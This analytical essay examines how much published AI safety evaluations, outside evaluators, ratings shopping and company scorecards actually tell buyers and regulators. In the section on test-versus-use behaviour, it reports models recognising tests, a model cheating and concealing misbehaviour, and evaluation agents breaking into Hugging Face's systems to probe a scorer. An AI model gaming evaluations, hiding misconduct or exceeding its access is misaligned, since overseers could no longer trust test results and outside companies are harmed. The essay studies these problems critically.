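A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with general ability. Users benefit when a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, whatever the cause. Dangerous-capability evaluations should correlate with ability, since they are meant to measure what a model can do. The correlation is a problem when a developer claims separate progress on safety, and the developer could address it by also publishing the score predicted from the model's ability.

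The models in the study are now old, and many people would call the two alignment tests measures of popularity. In later data from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who weren't trying to repeat the study, scores on 131 of 133 benchmarks tended to rise with general ability. But a benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five with the weakest link to general ability in their fitted model. Readers therefore can't assume that every safety score is really a measure of capability, and have to check each benchmark.

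### Whether good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much less informative a clean result would be if models recognised the test. Out of 100 models, 20 would misbehave in use, and a safety test catches 90% of those 20 if they don't recognise it. The other 80 all pass.

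| Misbehaving models that recognise the test and behave well in it | Models that pass | Chance that a model that passed would misbehave in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 2% |
| Half | 91 | 12% |
| All | 100 | 20% |

In the last row, passing the test carries no information. A failure would still be a serious warning in any of these cases, although the test could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model recognized that the setting was artificial and broke rules it would have kept in a real one.

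Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI found further incidents by monitoring its own use of the model and shared them with METR. METR found this reassuring because if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR might be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model could have learned to hide them. METR thinks a test before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its problems, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

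This reasoning is sound only if some other evidence could distinguish a safe model from one that hides its misconduct well. Otherwise no test result could reassure a reader, because good and bad results could both support the same suspicion. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary work can provide this evidence if the developer monitors that work and reports what it finds.

About two weeks after METR published its June report on Sol, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The June report had described a model breaking the rules of a test to improve its result, which was similar conduct on a smaller scale. A careful reader could have expected more cheating, but had little reason to expect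 an attack on an outside company. METR had mostly tested what Sol could do rather than how it tended to behave, and it made no forecast of this kind.

One incident that resembles an earlier warning isn't enough to show how well such warnings predict incidents. That also requires knowing how many models received similar warnings and caused no incident, and how many incidents came without a warning. METR's report did single out Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model in the same set-up.

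OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites a new evaluation, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, as part of the evidence that Astra is the company's best-aligned model. A good result would be some evidence that Astra won't repeat that failure, if Astra didn't recognise the scenario. It would be much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because the designers already knew what had gone wrong when they wrote the test.

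## Whether outside evaluators and scorecards restore the information

Unlike an ordinary reader, an outside evaluator can test a model before release without the public version's safeguards, and can inspect internal records that the developer will never publish. Readers who trust the evaluator then depend less on the developer's choice of tests and wording. But the evaluator may depend on the company it is judging for both income and access. Economists have studied similar arrangements in product certification and credit ratings, and three of their models show different ways the information can be lost again.

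### A certifier that reveals only a pass

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri considered a single certifier that measures quality perfectly and announces its fee and its reporting rule in advance. He found that in many settings this certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose the value of 150 AI models to a buyer ranges evenly from −50 to 100, with a negative value meaning that the model would do more harm than good. If the certifier publishes exact values, a developer will pay only if its model is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 50, and the developers of the best 50 models pay it, for a total of 2,500. If the certifier reports only that a model is worth more than zero, 100 models pass and buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay the average value of 50 for any of them and nothing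 for a model without a certificate. The certifier can then charge 100 developers almost 50 each and collect nearly 5,000.

Buyers learn which 50 models to avoid, but they can't tell a model worth 1 from a model worth 99. The certifier doubles its income without lying. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

No AI evaluator has this much power today, because developers can sell their AI models without a certificate and decide who gets to test them early. The theoretical model would become more relevant if a law or an insurer required a certificate that only one body could issue. Readers would then need that body to publish how far above or below the passing threshold each AI model scored.

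### Three honest evaluators and one published report

Competition among evaluators can also make published reports less informative if the developer sees several before choosing which one to publish. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models this problem. Its rating agencies are honest and make errors in both directions, but the seller publishes the most favourable rating and investors don't correct for that choice.

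For example, suppose a model's true safety score is 50, and each of three evaluators is equally likely to report 40, 50 or 60. Their reports average 50, but the highest of the three reports is 56.7 on average. If the model is harder to assess and the possible reports are 30, 50 and 70, the highest is 63.3 on average. Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect to explain why complex financial products could get inflated ratings from honest agencies. When a product is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the seller gains little by shopping for the highest rating.

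A pass-or-fail verdict also carries less information when developers can shop among evaluators. Suppose half of all models have adequate safeguards, and each evaluator independently clears 90% of those models and 30% of the others.

| What the reader sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A clearance from one evaluator, named before the test | 3.0 | 75% |
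| One clearance, after the developer privately asked all three | 1.5 | 60% |
| All three verdicts, two of them clearances | 1.3 | 56% |
| All three verdicts, all clearances | 27 | 96% |

A reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluators will estimate 75% when the right figure is 60%. Publishing every verdict solves the problem without making any evaluator more accurate. Three clearances would be weaker evidence than the last row suggests if the evaluators used the same method.

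Evaluators can honestly disagree about an AI model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how METR counted cheating. But ratings shopping also requires at least two evaluators who could answer the same question, and developers often hire different evaluators for different risks. A company that tests for cyber attacks isn't competing with one that tests for biological weapons.

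### When buyers take ratings on trust

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro assume that the agencies themselves can be dishonest. An agency can attract business by overstating quality, but it loses future business if investors find out. The paper shows that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value and when they expect less damage to their reputations. Both conditions are common in a boom. Investors who trust the inflated ratings lose money, unlike the banks that gain from a high rating because of regulation.

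In a simple version with invented numbers, an evaluator knows that a model is weak. A favourable report would earn it 2 for every buyer who believes reports without question. But the report would have a 20% chance of being exposed as false, which would cost the evaluator 500 in future business, so the expected loss is 100. The evaluator will be honest if there are 30 trusting buyers and dishonest if there are 70. If the chance of exposure falls to 5%, the expected loss is only 25, and 13 trusting buyers are enough to make dishonesty profitable.

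Danger ratings are closer to the second case, since errors in them can go undetected for years. Bolton and colleagues also found that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a seller that dislikes one agency's rating can go to the other.

### Who pays AI evaluators

The best public evidence on payments to outside evaluators comes from a survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard of AI companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the survey, OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to the company. It did not include Irregular, SecureBio or Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in that list, though it said all three had no ties to its governance. OpenAI also lets outside evaluators use its models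 for free in their tests, which it doesn't count as a financial incentive.

Google DeepMind reported that it pays evaluators for their time, regardless of their conclusions. That rules out the most direct form of influence, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid offending the client.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws the same warning from financial auditing. Auditors failed to stop huge frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the paper attributes such failures partly to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between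 auditing and industry. It also calls for ways to fund audits without relying on the audited company.

Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI or want to audit it, so they stand to gain if developers have to buy more audits. That is a reason to discount their view of how much auditing the industry needs, but the paper's description of current practice is unflattering to evaluators too.

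An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without being paid for its verdict. Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. To test whether such a ranking could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith, they simulated two data companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

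GPT-4o and Claude stood in for the two companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 49% of the time, while Claude preferred it 61% of the time. Neither company had given its client any test questions, so the 12-point difference probably came from the judges' own tastes. The experiment involved only one pair of judges, both AI models, and Bansal and Maini didn't find this bias in Scale AI's actual rankings.

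### Who lets evaluators in, and for how long

Developers can influence evaluators through access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has, and that the rest depended on private contracts whose terms were rarely public. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The need to stay on good terms applies even to evaluators that take no money from developers.

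Some developers give outside evaluators considerable access. OpenAI gave several evaluators both early versions and final release candidates of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also received prototypes of the model's safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor GPT-5.5, which made it easier to look for weaknesses. Google DeepMind gave evaluators of Gemini 3.1 Pro a version without the safeguards relevant to their tests.

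Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several evaluators may have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the release. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they had given any evaluator was between two and three weeks.

A clean result should be more reassuring when the test was longer. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous ability, evaluators have a 10% chance of finding it on each day of testing, and they never raise a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to only 15% after three days of testing, but to 3% after 20 days. A system card that names a respected evaluator but omits the length of the test leaves out much of what readers need to interpret the result.

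More time wouldn't help an evaluator that can't afford a test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running the model.

Outside evaluations may also come too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests finished only after its staff were using the model widely. A clean report at that point can still inform customers. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, before any public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing.

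The released model may differ slightly from the one evaluators tested. Google DeepMind disclosed in the survey that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and didn't mention them in the model card. The changes probably mattered little, but readers of the card couldn't judge that for themselves.

### Who may publish

OpenAI lets evaluators publish test results for a released model without its approval, but they need approval to publish confidential details from before the release. The company has the final say on what its system cards include, though it lets evaluators check its summaries for factual errors. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of evaluators' findings and also has the final say on what that summary includes.

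A developer with a right of approval may not use it to censor bad news. METR published a report on an OpenAI model after OpenAI had reviewed the report, and stated that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. Some government institutes prefer to keep their full findings private, so a missing report may be the evaluator's choice. But readers can rule out ratings shopping only if they know who tested the model and whether each evaluator was free to publish an unfavourable result.

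Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust from the company. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an early example. At level 2, auditors need more access to private information and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically impossible for now. Readers could use these labels to judge how much weight to give a clean result, which they can't do with a simple pass.

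### The FrontierMath dispute

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, stress that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

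In January 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu replied on the forum LessWrong. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the funding, especially to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but not a set that Epoch was holding back to test models independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit the same month that he thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

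A hidden set of problems provides much better evidence than a verbal promise. Suppose a developer reports 25%, and a skeptic thinks the model would solve only 10% of problems it hadn't seen. On 50 hidden problems, a model that solves 25% would get at least eight right about 95% of the time, while one that solves 10% would do so about 12% of the time. Whoever paid for the test, a score of eight or more would therefore favour the developer's claim by about 8 to 1.

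The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different set of problems, and the released model was not the version OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. It is also some evidence of Epoch's independence that it published a figure far below the one its funder had advertised.

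Branford and Kraft's conclusion is therefore too strong, although the secrecy did real damage. Readers in December 2024 and most of the contributors couldn't allow for a conflict of interest they didn't know about. Epoch would have lost far less credibility by disclosing the funding at the start than it did when the arrangement came out.

### A simulation of a captured evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if an evaluator took money from the developers it ranked. The simulation covers 40 months and includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers, all imaginary. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others AI models make their decisions.

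In the captured version, developers pay the evaluator for extra attempts at each benchmark and keep their best score. They can also pay for an early indication of which skills its new benchmarks will reward. Some developers have parent companies that help with these costs, which gives them an advantage on the leaderboard.

The researchers hypothesized that capture would shift customers towards developers that invested more in safety, but the runs with AI decision-makers contradicted this. A developer called Apex gained 8 percentage points of market share on average, while the share of its budget it spent on safety fell by 2 points. Average safety spending across the market also fell slightly. Dave and colleagues think Apex gained because it was well placed to use the extra attempts.

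The effect of capture on market concentration also differed between the two kinds of run. The study measures concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares, so 1 means that a single company has every customer. Capture raised concentration by 0.041 in the 30 fixed-rule runs, although chance could easily explain a change of that size. In the runs with AI decision-makers, capture lowered it by 0.029.

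Only two pairs of runs used AI decision-makers, so neither result is well established. In both pairs, capture slightly widened the gap between benchmark scores and how well the models met customers' needs. This is expected if developers keep the best of several attempts, but the researchers treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction, not its size. The simulation can suggest effects to look for in real markets but can't show that paying an evaluator causes them.

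The study's larger experiment suggests that private tests don't fully solve the problem either. When the evaluator replaced all 13 public benchmarks with private ones, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on ten but grew on three. One of the three was a clinical benchmark that mainly tested medical knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the developers had already worked hard to improve, so scores rose although the models were no better for customers. The researchers chose how the private tests would differ from the public ones, and they didn't check whether any real benchmark differs that way.

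### Grading developers from their own documents

Scorecards compare companies' safety practices, mostly without testing their models. For the July 2026 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers about nine companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven independent experts graded the companies, each in the areas they knew. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

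| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | C− | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | D− |
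| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the cut-offs that fit the other eight companies imply the C in its table of grades.

These grades measure a mix of safety and disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that reveals little about good ones, and it has to assume that official statements are true. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The latter measures agreement with a policy more than the safety of any model.

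The current harms area relies less on what companies write about themselves, because it includes outsiders' benchmarks and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than Meta there but lower overall, partly because neither has published a safety framework. A buyer interested in how products behave could therefore reach a different ranking from the overall one. The higher scores don't show that the two companies' models are safer than Meta's, since the area also covers privacy and military use.

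Leaving out the information-sharing area would lower every company's average but keep the top four in the same order. This only partly tests how much disclosure affects the grades, because experts also relied on companies' documents in most other areas.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say more explicitly that they grade documents. They work at the nonprofit SaferAI and scored 12 companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

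The scores show whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. Their main advantage is that readers can check them, because Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 judgements. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. A low score can be informative even if the company's private practices are excellent, because outsiders can't hold it to a promise it hasn't made. A high score is weaker evidence of safety, since any company can write a good document.

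Anthropic ranked first on both scorecards, but the two results are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its section on safety frameworks. The experts did their own scoring, so the institute's result adds some information, but a mistake in the shared evidence could affect both.

### Whether companies change after a bad grade

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Meta, the most encouraging case in the latest index, rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework.

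Other companies moved in the opposite direction. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, didn't answer the survey. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. Any pressure the grades put on companies was too weak to protect these promises.

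None of these changes shows what effect the grades had. Meta may have improved its framework because of new laws, and the institute links the recent wave of updates to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. The scorecard also has one new expert and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its behaviour stayed the same.

A scorecard that added a criterion no law required would provide better evidence. If graded companies then improved on that criterion faster than similar ungraded companies, the grade would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also have to check whether the companies' practices changed, because a company can raise its score just by rewriting a document.

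### Audit laws and pledges in 2026

Several moves in 2026 aim to make outside checking depend less on developers' goodwill. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315, along with California's and New York's frontier AI laws, as state legislation in force or due to take effect. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help readers find out who had checked a company, but it wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

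On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the incentives that Bolton and colleagues described will remain. The audits would be more informative if companies named their auditors before the work began and let them publish the results.

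In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer form of supervision, with outside evaluators embedded in the company, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could solve several of the problems that brief tests before release have. They would have more time, could watch how staff use a model internally, and might see a dangerous result before the developer decided what to publish. But they would work among the people they were judging and could lose their access if the company withdrew its voluntary commitment. Their reports deserve more weight if an outside body pays them, the company can't dismiss them for unwelcome findings, and they can publish those findings without its approval.

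## How buyers and users respond to published evaluations

A published result can affect a buyer's choice only if the buyer sees it, understands it and cares about what it measures. Experiments are the best way to test whether it does, because researchers can show the result to some people and not others while keeping everything else the same. Sales and usage figures are weaker evidence, since a new model and its scores usually come out on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. Interviews can help researchers understand how people make decisions, but not how much difference a score makes.

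### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, put 330 people in an artificial market for AI systems. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

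Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons in the study, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer had been correct, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

The groups also differed in what they could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, others saw each system's accuracy in earlier tests, which was either about 65% or about 90%. All the good systems had scored about 90%, but so had a third of the lemons. Those lemons then failed on new cases because their training data was poor. Under full disclosure, a final group also saw a rating of the training data, which was enough to identify every lemon.

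The accuracy figure is a fair stand-in for a benchmark score that is correct but doesn't always predict how a model will perform in use. A good system was three times as likely as a lemon to have a high figure, a likelihood ratio of 3. With six lemons, for example, four good systems and two lemons had high figures. Someone who chose among the six systems with high figures would get a good system two times out of three, and a correct answer 65% of the time.

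The last column of the table converts Erlei and colleagues' estimates from prize money into correct answers.

| Lemons among ten systems | Correct answers if the system is picked at random | Correct answers if it is picked from those with a high figure | Measured gain from partial disclosure, per ten decisions (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
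| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.7) |

The accuracy figures clearly helped in the first two markets. In the third, the gain was small enough to be chance.

Participants gained by choosing better systems. With accuracy figures on display, the odds that a participant who delegated to AI would pick a lemon fell by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. The figures had no detectable effect on how often people delegated in any of the three markets.

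This is most surprising in the market with six lemons. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to answer about 55% of questions correctly on their own. A system picked at random would do worse than that, but one picked by its accuracy figure would do better, so the figures should have led many people to start delegating. Instead, the measured odds of delegating were about 11% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the original odds to 1.75 times them, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

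Erlei and colleagues suggest that people used the figures less well when lemons were common, perhaps because doing so took more mental effort. A simpler explanation is that the figures were less useful in those markets. Someone who always chose a system with a high figure would still get a lemon 13% of the time with three lemons, 33% with six and 75% with nine. Erlei and colleagues report that participants in the nine-lemon market chose lemons 55 percentage points too often, but they must be using a different benchmark, because a rate 55 points above 75% would exceed 100%.

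Only 30 people had full disclosure, all of them in the market with nine lemons. They got 3.0 more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 3.7). They delegated just 58% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating every decision to such a system would have given them about five more correct answers out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general, but the experiment can't separate these reasons.

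Real buyers are in a harder position than the participants were. The researchers guaranteed that the accuracy figures were true and told participants how often a lemon would have a high figure, while a buyer reading a system card has to guess whether the figures are true and how often a bad model would score well. The participants also had more to gain from the figures than most buyers do, since a lemon that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question is far worse than tossing a coin. A company choosing between two good models would benefit much less from a score that distinguished them.

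### Adding documentation to 42 models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in a real market, Hugging Face, a site where anyone can download AI models. Many models there have a descriptive page called a model card. Of the 32,111 cards the researchers analysed, 74% had a section on how the developer trained the model and only 15% had one on evaluation.

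Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers of popular models have more reason to write cards, so this doesn't show that cards attract users. To test whether they do, the researchers chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. In November 2022, a member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for them, averaging about 600 words. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

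Downloads of the 16 models with cards in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), and downloads of their comparison models rose by 2.4%. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, nearly all of it from the later batch.

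Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. That explanation is weak, because the holiday would also have affected the comparison models, and it fell within the three weeks after the later batch too. The later batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the rise. The study is therefore modest evidence that better documentation increases downloads.

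The cards contained no safety ratings, so the download result isn't evidence about how users respond to them. It also can't show that readers found the models more trustworthy, because a page that explains what a model is for and how to install it could increase downloads by making the model easier to use. The writer of the cards also had no stake in any particular model, unlike a developer writing its own system card.

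### Usage around three model releases

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It follows the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on the Aider programming benchmark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% with extended reasoning turned off. Gemini was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) compared with $3 for Claude. But programmers on OpenRouter continued to use Claude more.

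Several things besides ignoring the scores could explain their behavior. OpenRouter at first offered only an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was free but limited how many requests programmers could send. The data also end less than three weeks after Google released the model, so many customers may not have finished testing it. Fradkin adds that Claude may have been better in ways that benchmarks miss, had a stronger brand, or worked better with particular programming tools.

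The other two releases are also inconclusive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model without record scores, soon overtook every model in its comparison group in use, and use of the others did not obviously drop either. Fradkin takes this as a sign that some releases expand the market.

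Rivals could still have lost share, because total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold in those three months, from 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion. A model that stayed at 10 billion tokens a day would have seen its share fall from 20% to 4%. The data are also unrepresentative, because they overrepresent programming and role-play and leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

To isolate the effect of a score, researchers would need cases where the score changed but the model didn't. This could happen when a benchmark's operator corrects an error, or when an outsider publishes a much lower score for a model already on sale. If customers then left that model faster than similar models with unchanged scores, the new score would be the likely cause.

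### Satisfied users and personal rankings

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025. The survey received 388 responses, mostly through technology forums, and most comparisons used 237 of these. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The survey was too small to show that the three assistants are equally good. Only 45 people rated Claude, so the comparison with ChatGPT could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point. People also rated only the assistants they used, and those who disliked one had probably stopped using it.

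Satisfaction also depends on what people are used to. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is far larger than any gap between the leading assistants. Both groups rated the same product, so its quality can't explain the difference.

Users could also be equally satisfied with the leading assistants because benchmark scores helped each of them find the one that suited them, so equal satisfaction doesn't show that users ignore scores. Survey respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including answer quality, price, speed and recommendations, but benchmark scores and safety evaluations weren't on the list. Scores may still have had an indirect effect. DeepSeek users rated word of mouth as their most important reason, at 4.02 out of 5, and some of the people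 who recommended DeepSeek may have seen a leaderboard.

Average satisfaction also hides differences between tasks. For technical and analytical work, users rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a gap of 0.81 points. In overall satisfaction, the two were only 0.29 points apart. A buyer who wants a model for one kind of work may therefore learn little from an overall score.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked how well a public ranking matches individual users' preferences, using 2023 votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They selected the 115 of 13,383 voters who had voted at least 25 times, ranked the models separately for each person, and compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes.

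The correlation between personal and public rankings depended heavily on the ranking method. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, it averaged 0.43 (95% confidence interval: 0.39 to 0.48) with Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, but only 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) with the Bradley-Terry method, which fits all of a person's votes at once. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that public rankings do not capture most people's preferences.

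Much of the disagreement could be noise, however. The data covered 20 models, so a person who voted 25 times would have seen each model only two or three times if the votes were evenly spread. A model whose answers that person really prefers 60% of the time would still have a 35% chance of losing at least two of three contests. People with identical tastes would therefore end up with quite different personal rankings.

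Noise may also explain why the two methods disagree. The basic Bradley-Terry method gives an extreme rating to a model that wins its only contest, while Elo moves it only slightly from its starting point. One could check for noise by splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models separately from each half. If the two rankings matched each other no better than they matched the public ranking, there would be little evidence of personal taste. The study gives buyers a reason to try a model on their own work, but it probably overstates how often the public ranking is wrong for them.

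### Why a low score can matter more than a high one

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but those in product and policy rarely thought a score was enough to justify a decision.

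In interviews, a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another interviewee had never seen anyone "do anything super critical based on a benchmark". Good scores mattered more in research, where a method that didn't beat the existing record could be hard to publish.

Buyers can reasonably give a bad score more weight than a good one. In an invented example, 40 of 100 models suit a company's needs, and a public benchmark passes 95% of the suitable models and half of the unsuitable ones. A pass raises the chance that a model is suitable from 40% to about 56%, while a fail lowers it to about 6%.

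| Benchmark result | Suitable models | Unsuitable models | Chance that a model is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 38 | 30 | 56% |
| Fail | 2 | 30 | 6% |

A pass raises the chance that a model is suitable from 40% to only 56%, so the company still needs to test it. A fail lowers the chance to 6%, which may be enough to drop it. Public benchmarks could often work this way, because they measure general skills that a job requires but that aren't enough to do it well.

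Several interviewees had built their own tests. One who worked on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't predict how well a model would do in a clinic. Some test builders asked experts in the field to help choose the tasks and decide what counted as a good answer. A technology company instead checked its models by hand, because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for an automatic score to capture.

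An interviewee who worked in policy needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms, not just whether it was better than the previous one. An official has the same difficulty with scores that every developer has tuned equally.

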